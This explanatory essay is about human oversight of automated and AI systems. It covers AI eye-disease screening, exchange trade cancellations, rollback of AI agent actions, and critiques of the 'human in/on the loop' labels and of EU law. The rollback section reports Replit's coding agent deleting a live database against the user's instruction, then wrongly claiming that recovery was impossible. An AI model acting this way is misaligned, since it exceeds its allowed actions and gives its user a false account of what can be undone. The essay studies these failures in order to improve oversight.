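AI began diagnosing diabetic eye disease without a doctor's approval before it began prescribing in Utah. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of a patient's retinas in an ordinary clinic. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the images.

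In the trial behind that decision, Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues compared the program's results with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images. The program detected 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease, or 87%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, or 90%.

Specialists review only one of these two kinds of error. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The program wrongly refers about 94 healthy people, and a specialist corrects each error at the next appointment. It also misses about 13 people with the disease, who go home believing they are fine. Nobody reviews their results, so the next annual test is the only planned chance to correct them.

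The second test would leave only one or two of the 13 undetected if the tests were independent, but whatever made the program miss a patient's disease the first time may well make it miss the disease again. The disease usually develops slowly, so a year's delay is less dangerous than it would be for sepsis, though lost sight often doesn't return. A clinic could estimate how many cases it misses by sending a random sample of the people it clears to a specialist. In this example, a sample of 100 would have about an 80% chance of including at least one missed case.

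Later evidence is mixed. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven automated screening systems on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans and found that they detected between 51% and 86% of the cases human graders had identified. The researchers didn't name the systems, so the results can't show how IDx-DR performs, but they are good evidence that success in one company's trial doesn't carry over to every product or clinic.

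But many patients never see a specialist. A 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone offered the AI exam completed it, while only 22% of those referred had an exam within six months. At those rates, a program that detects 87% of cases would find 87 of 100 people with diabetic eye disease, while a perfect specialist would find 22. Requiring a doctor to approve each result could therefore leave more disease undetected if it meant that fewer people got tested.

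### Cancelling trades

Stock exchanges can undo some mistakes completely. On January 24, 2023, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions in more than 250 stocks. An opening auction collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. The exchange blamed a manual error involving its backup system. Its main system treated the auctions as already finished and went straight to ordinary trading, with few orders available at sensible prices. Share prices of large companies, including Walmart and McDonald's, swung sharply within minutes.

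The exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades. It could do this partly because every trade had a time, a price and two identifiable parties. The settlement delay also helped. In 2023, shares and money changed hands two business days after a trade, so cancelling a trade on the same day removed an obligation before anyone had paid. The delay is now one business day.

US exchanges have rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. A firm generally has to ask within 30 minutes, and the exchange compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually the price of the previous trade. Under the standard thresholds, the two must differ by at least 10% for a stock costing up to $25, 5% for one costing up to $50, and 3% above that. The thresholds are wider when many stocks are involved. Since late 2022, most trades inside the price bands have not been eligible for cancellation, because the bands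 are supposed to prevent extreme prices.

The rules are strict because cancelling a trade can harm someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at a mistaken price of $60 and sells them a few minutes later at $95. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold 1,000 shares without owning any. The trader then has to buy 1,000 shares at the normal price of $100, which turns an apparent profit of $35,000 into a loss of $5,000.

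Any threshold also treats similar trades very differently. After the crash of May 6, 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at 59% below it got nothing back. After Knight Capital's failure, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so the firm was left with most of its losses. A more generous rule would have helped Knight, but it would discourage people from buying in a crash, because they could not be sure of keeping what they bought. It would also give firms less reason to set tight limits on their own programs.

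### Rolling back an AI agent's work

Software can often be restored to an earlier state, or rolled back, much more cleanly than a market can. A snapshot is a copy of files or a database at one moment. Version history keeps each saved change, so a developer can compare versions and bring back an old one.

Suppose a database takes a snapshot every hour, an agent deletes a table at 10:40 in the morning, and someone notices at 3:00 that afternoon. Restoring the 10:00 snapshot recovers the table but loses everything customers have entered in the last five hours. If the database also logs every change, an administrator can replay the log up to 10:39 and recover almost the whole table. Orders placed after the deletion still need separate treatment, because some may depend on data that was missing at the time, and more of these orders accumulate the longer the deletion goes unnoticed.

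The deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 shows why the agent shouldn't decide whether recovery is possible. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. He had told it to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

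If he had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could restore in minutes. Wrongly believing that a backup exists would be worse, because a user may then approve a deletion that nobody can undo. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable, and the company moved to separate test databases from live ones automatically and make backups easier to restore.

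A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. If the same access key controls the database and its snapshots, one faulty command can destroy both, which is another common-cause failure. People also need to practice restoring data, because a backup that nobody has tested may be incomplete.

Rollback works only on systems that have kept their earlier state. Once an action affects someone outside those systems, the best available remedy is usually a second action that compensates for the first.

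| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | A correction or apology | The recipient has read it and may have acted on it |
| Leaking data | Changing exposed passwords, asking for copies to be deleted | Copies that nobody knows about |
| Making a payment | A refund or a dispute with the bank | Money sent to a thief |
| Publishing false information | A retraction | Readers who never see the retraction |

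A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. An email program with an "undo send" button holds each message for a few seconds before sending it, so the button is really a veto. An agent's messages could wait for ten minutes and its payments for a day. This would help only if somebody reviewed them in that time, and it would be a nuisance for a user with an urgent message to answer.

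How much control an action needs beforehand therefore depends heavily on what happens if it is wrong. In the earlier example of an approval step, 83 hours of review caught six of ten errors. If restoring the right state costs $50 per error, catching those six saves $300, so it makes more sense to let the system act and fix its mistakes later. If each error sends $100,000 to a thief, catching six saves $600,000, so the review is worth its cost.

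This comparison does not hold when a single error would be catastrophic. After the strike on the school at Minab, the US military could correct its target list, which might protect another school, but only a check before the missile was launched could have saved the children who died there.

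## Whether the three labels mislead

A doctor who audits last month's prescriptions and an exchange that cancels a mistaken trade both control an automated system, but none of the three labels describes what they do. Critics also make the more serious charge that the labels mislead people about the systems they do cover.

### One weapon with three labels

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead, circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A soldier has to launch it. Its software then picks out an armored vehicle and sends a picture to the soldier, who has 20 seconds to reject the target. If the soldier does nothing, the drone dives, and no signal can turn it away in the last four seconds of the dive.

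| What counts as the decision | The soldier's part | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Nothing flies until the soldier acts | In the loop |
| Choice of target | The software's choice stands unless the soldier rejects it | On the loop |
| Final strike | Nobody can stop the dive | Out of the loop |

All three labels are correct. The manufacturer can advertise the first and a campaigner can quote the third, and neither would be lying.

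The problem also arises outside weapons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, gives the example of an elevator. Every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor, but if the task is only to move the car between floors, nobody has been in the loop since elevator operators disappeared.

The choice also affects whom the rules cover. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross said that a definition of autonomous weapons should focus on selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who build, train and use software that only recommends targets, even though its recommendations can get people killed.

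Stating which decision a label refers to mostly keeps it from misleading, but only if someone other than the seller chooses that decision. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target, which would make the munition an autonomous weapon no matter who launched it. Other descriptions of control, such as "in charge", also mean little until someone specifies what the person is in charge of.

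### Present, but without time or authority

Suppose two banks both keep a human in the loop by requiring a loan officer to approve every loan that their software recommends. At one bank, the officer handles 20 applications in an eight-hour day, reads each applicant's file and can refuse any of them. At the other, the officer handles 400 a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, sees only a score and needs a manager's permission to overrule the software.

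Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. They deliberately don't require that person to be effective, because they are describing how lawmakers use the idea, and many laws put a person into a process without making sure the person can do the job.

Green (2021) examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms and argues that they share a weakness, because people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Some of the policies forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and some ask for "meaningful" human input. The policies make matters worse because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the human as the safeguard.

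Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would be slow, and for many tools the evidence doesn't exist yet, though Green would probably see that as a reason not to use them.

Companies also have reasons to use "human in the loop" loosely, a practice Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which left out systems in which a human played a role. Under it, a company could have benefited from mentioning a human in the loop without explaining what that person did.

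One defense of the label is that it describes a person's position, and three words can't also convey how well that person does the job. Position is worth knowing because a well-informed expert who can't act is no safeguard. It is also easier to check than the quality of the work. An inspector can find out whether software waits for approval by trying it. Checking whether the approvals are sound requires something like planting errors for the reviewer to catch, and experts may still disagree about the results.

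Lawmakers can add the missing conditions. Colorado's law on government use of facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions, by trained people with the authority to change them. A similar rule for lending would help give the second loan officer that authority, but the law's definition doesn't guarantee more than 72 seconds for a review.

People may also judge the human in the loop by the wrong standard. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that this person might have, not all of which involve catching errors. A parole official may be there to give a prisoner reasons, or because people feel that a human being should decide such things. Someone else may be there to slow a process down. An official who rarely catches a mistake could still perform these roles well. But laws seldom specify the role, so it is hard to tell whether the person is succeeding. A person who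 gives convincing reasons for a wrong decision may also make it harder to challenge.

### The ranking that people read into them

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are evidence that safety does not necessarily fall with each step from "in" to "on" to "out", even though the words suggest a person moving away from the action. One crew was in the loop and the other was apparently on it.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, human intervention made an accident worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Automatic pumps started as designed, but the instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

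A late handover can be just as useless. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. The drivers had too little time to do much, even though moving from supervising a car to driving it sounds like more human control.

"Humans in the Loop" calls the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers look at such a list and assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. The combination can also create errors that neither would make alone, such as a bungled handover. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, which is consistent with this.

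Moving people out of most decisions might improve the decisions they still make. *How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) suggests that experts review an algorithm's decisions only on appeal. Checking 10,000 insurance decisions for one minute each would take a reviewer about 167 hours. If only 400 people appealed, the reviewer could spend 25 minutes on each case in the same time. But an appeal comes after the decision, and only from people who suspect a mistake. A patient whom a program wrongly clears of eye disease has no reason to appeal, and the victim of a missile strike has no chance to.

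Defenders of the labels can fairly say that the definitions don't rank them by safety. Ranking "in the loop" as safest is also roughly right in many cases. Requiring human approval is usually safer when doing nothing is a safe alternative, as it is to deleting files or paying strangers, but not when intercepting missiles, where the harm comes from waiting.

### Who gets the blame

Elish compares some operators to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

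Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made serious errors, but the control room had no direct display of the critical water level, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. The presidential commission found systemic problems behind the accident and recommended better control rooms. It also concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor without the human failures.

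In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever that software was driving. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

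The law can encourage companies to shift blame onto the people who supervise their systems. According to Crootof and colleagues, a carmaker that hands control to the driver in an emergency may make the driver more likely to be held liable, even if the handover makes a crash more likely. People who supervise AI agents may be in an even worse position. If Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are right that supervising agents erodes a person's ability to supervise them, companies could end up blaming people for a weakness the job caused.

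Elish herself gives the strongest counterexample to the idea that blame always falls on the nearest person. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, but the technicians who ran it largely escaped blame. They had no way to see that anything was wrong, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. A slow investigation may therefore help keep blame off operators.

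Some operators also deserve part of the blame. Video showed the Uber driver looking down until just before the impact. Crootof and colleagues accept that holding people responsible can be fair if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The driver had the power, and she probably would have had some time if she had been watching, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

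The labels' contribution is less clear. Newspapers blamed the operators in 1979 without relying on the phrase "human in the loop". A company can presumably blame a human more easily if it can show that the human approved every decision, but Elish's cases don't test this. She also selected these accidents to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them causally, by whether the system would produce its output without the person.

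A person is in the loop if the system can't produce its output without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate, because the process stops until the person contributes. A person is on the loop, and works like a switch, if the system produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override that output, or change the process itself.

A mandatory signature is a gate even if the person signs without reading. If an AI agent asks for approval but goes ahead when nobody answers within a minute, the person is a switch, even though the screen may show the same "yes" and "no" buttons as a gate would. Someone who watches and correctly decides not to intervene makes no difference to that output. Baum and Laux still consider the watching valuable, because the person would have stopped a faulty output.

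A switch can work at three different times. In the file-clearing program, they would look like this:

| When the person corrects | Baum and Laux's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During the action | Synchronous | The administrator watches the list and cancels a deletion before it happens |
| After it | Asynchronous | The administrator reads the weekly log and changes the rule for next time |
| Before it | Anticipatory | The administrator bars the program from certain folders and revises the list as problems appear |

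Only synchronous correction can change a particular decision once the system is making it. Correction is synchronous if it comes before the decision takes effect, however many hours that takes. This includes the case where the program holds its deletions until someone has looked through the day's batch. A choice made in advance counts as anticipatory correction only if people can revise it while the system is in service; otherwise it is part of the design.

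One person can hold several of these positions. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. A driver who can adjust how sensitive the brakes are also has anticipatory control over the braking. Baum and Laux would therefore handle the munition with three labels by applying the test separately to each process.

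They also separate a person's place in the loop from competence. They define a "human overseer" as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A person who approves everything without thinking is in the loop but is not an overseer. Oversight is always a form of correction in this account, and a well-prepared person who can stop the system may protect people better than a careless one who must approve its actions.

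The same person can both help make a decision and review it, but these roles conflict because people are badly placed to criticize decisions they helped make. Baum and Laux suggest having another person review the overall pattern of decisions, or having the system flag where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

Independence can be weak even when the roles are separate. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a risk score against the rest of the case with an intensive-care clinician whose sense of danger has, over years of use, come to follow the software's predictions. The clinician can override an alert but may miss the same dangers as the software.

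Baum and Laux's account is clearer than the usual definitions, but it has some awkward results. If either of two doctors can approve a prescription, neither is necessary, so on a literal reading of the definition neither is in the loop. This is fairly easy to fix by treating "an approving doctor" as one role. The wide meaning of "on the loop" is a bigger problem. If an army revises its missiles' search area between missions, the account seems to put someone on the loop of a missile that nobody can recall. Most readers would take "on the loop" to mean that someone can recall it.

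Undoing an action doesn't fit well either, because asynchronous correction is meant to change what the system does next. It covers changing the rule for old files more naturally than restoring a deleted file, though the file's owner may care most about getting it back. Baum and Laux also don't settle how much risk reduction is "substantial", and they admit that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

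### Two European laws

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Baum and Laux read this wording as requiring a person to be part of the decision. On the wording alone, a person who rubber-stamps it might be enough.

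The article also applies mainly to the last step of a decision. Suppose software ranks 1,000 job applicants and a manager reads the top 50 and hires one. A person made the final choice, but the software had in practice already excluded 950 people. Crootof and colleagues cite a warning by the researchers Reuben Binns and Michael Veale that this is a huge potential loophole. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

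Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can do, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this calls for a switch and a person prepared to use it. They think Article 14 may therefore protect people better than the GDPR's Article 22, whose wording seems to demand more human involvement.

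The contrast is probably less sharp in practice. Regulators don't accept token human involvement under data protection law. Wilson and colleagues note that Britain's regulator insists on "meaningful" input, but they complain that organizations rarely explain how they achieve it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also generally forbids acting on a match until two people have confirmed it.

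Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The draft required providers to make overseers aware of automation bias but gave no guidance on how, and it mentioned only in its preamble that overseers need competence, training and authority. The final Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers who have all three, but it still doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch.

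Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that Cooley dates to July 24 postponed it. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), it will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or grading students, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products. Medical devices are in the second group. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

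### Longer scales and broader terms

Engineers had a finer scale long before these laws. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in 1978, and Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated them in a well-known paper in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At the levels between, the computer may suggest one option (level 4), carry it out if the person approves (level 5), allow a limited time for a veto (level 6), or act first and then inform the person (level 7).

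The 2000 paper applied the scale separately to gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system could then be highly automated in finding targets and hardly automated in firing at them, which a single label can't express. But Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 looks like any other step, although it is where the system stops needing a person's approval and instead acts unless a person vetoes it. The three labels show that change more clearly than the ten levels do.

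In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's advisory panel, recommended giving up levels of autonomy. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* found that the levels gave designers little help because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how it and its operator work together. The board wanted designers to ask how people and machines should divide the work at each level of command and each phase of a mission. That is better advice for someone building a system, but a rule about which weapons need special approval has to sort weapons into classes, as Directive 3000.09 did four months later.

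"Meaningful human control" describes the goal instead of a level of control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) presents it as a way to study how much influence people should have over an action and how aware they must be of the facts and the moral stakes. One philosophical version, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that someone who understands the system be responsible for what it does. The concept covers the right things, but two officials could agree on every fact about the loitering munition and still disagree about whether the soldier's control is meaningful.

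Researchers have begun to rank AI agents by autonomy too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only watch the agent or switch it off. The roles are easy to picture, and the paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. But a developer may move through several roles in a ten-minute session, just as they may move between the three labels.

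In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) replaced a single scale with eight, each with five levels. Two of them had earlier proposed a single scale for AI in software engineering, and they came to think that it concealed more than it revealed. The new scales include how much authority an agent has, how well the system contains the agent, and how people oversee it. A higher level isn't automatically better, because they think the safeguards need to match the agent's authority. The scheme comes from 18 interviews, and nobody has yet shown that organizations that use it have fewer accidents.

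### The case for keeping the labels

Eight scales with five levels each allow 390,625 different profiles. No commander or legislator will remember them, and a company that rates itself can be generous on all eight scales. Bosch and colleagues think single scales are still used after years of criticism largely because executives find them easier to follow. That is an advantage when a busy person has to decide whether a system may act without human approval.

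A short label can also mark a legal boundary. If a law forbids a system to complete a named action until a person approves it, engineers know what to build and inspectors know what to test. A requirement for "effective" or "meaningful" control is closer to what people want, but regulators and courts may need years to work out what it means. Crootof and colleagues accept that a narrow focus is sometimes useful, but they object that lawmakers usually adopt it without thinking about what it leaves out.

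The claim that everyone understands the labels is weaker. Pentagon officials have used them incorrectly to describe their own policy, and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines gave "on the loop" an unusual meaning. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including many people whom others would call "on" it. If a contract promises a human in the loop, the buyer could therefore expect a person to approve decisions when the seller means only that a person can cancel them.

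Better terms wouldn't have fixed the second loan officer's job. A bank could put that officer at level 5 of the ten-level scale, call the officer an "approver", or describe the arrangement as meaningful human control, and the officer would still have to decide in 72 seconds using a score.
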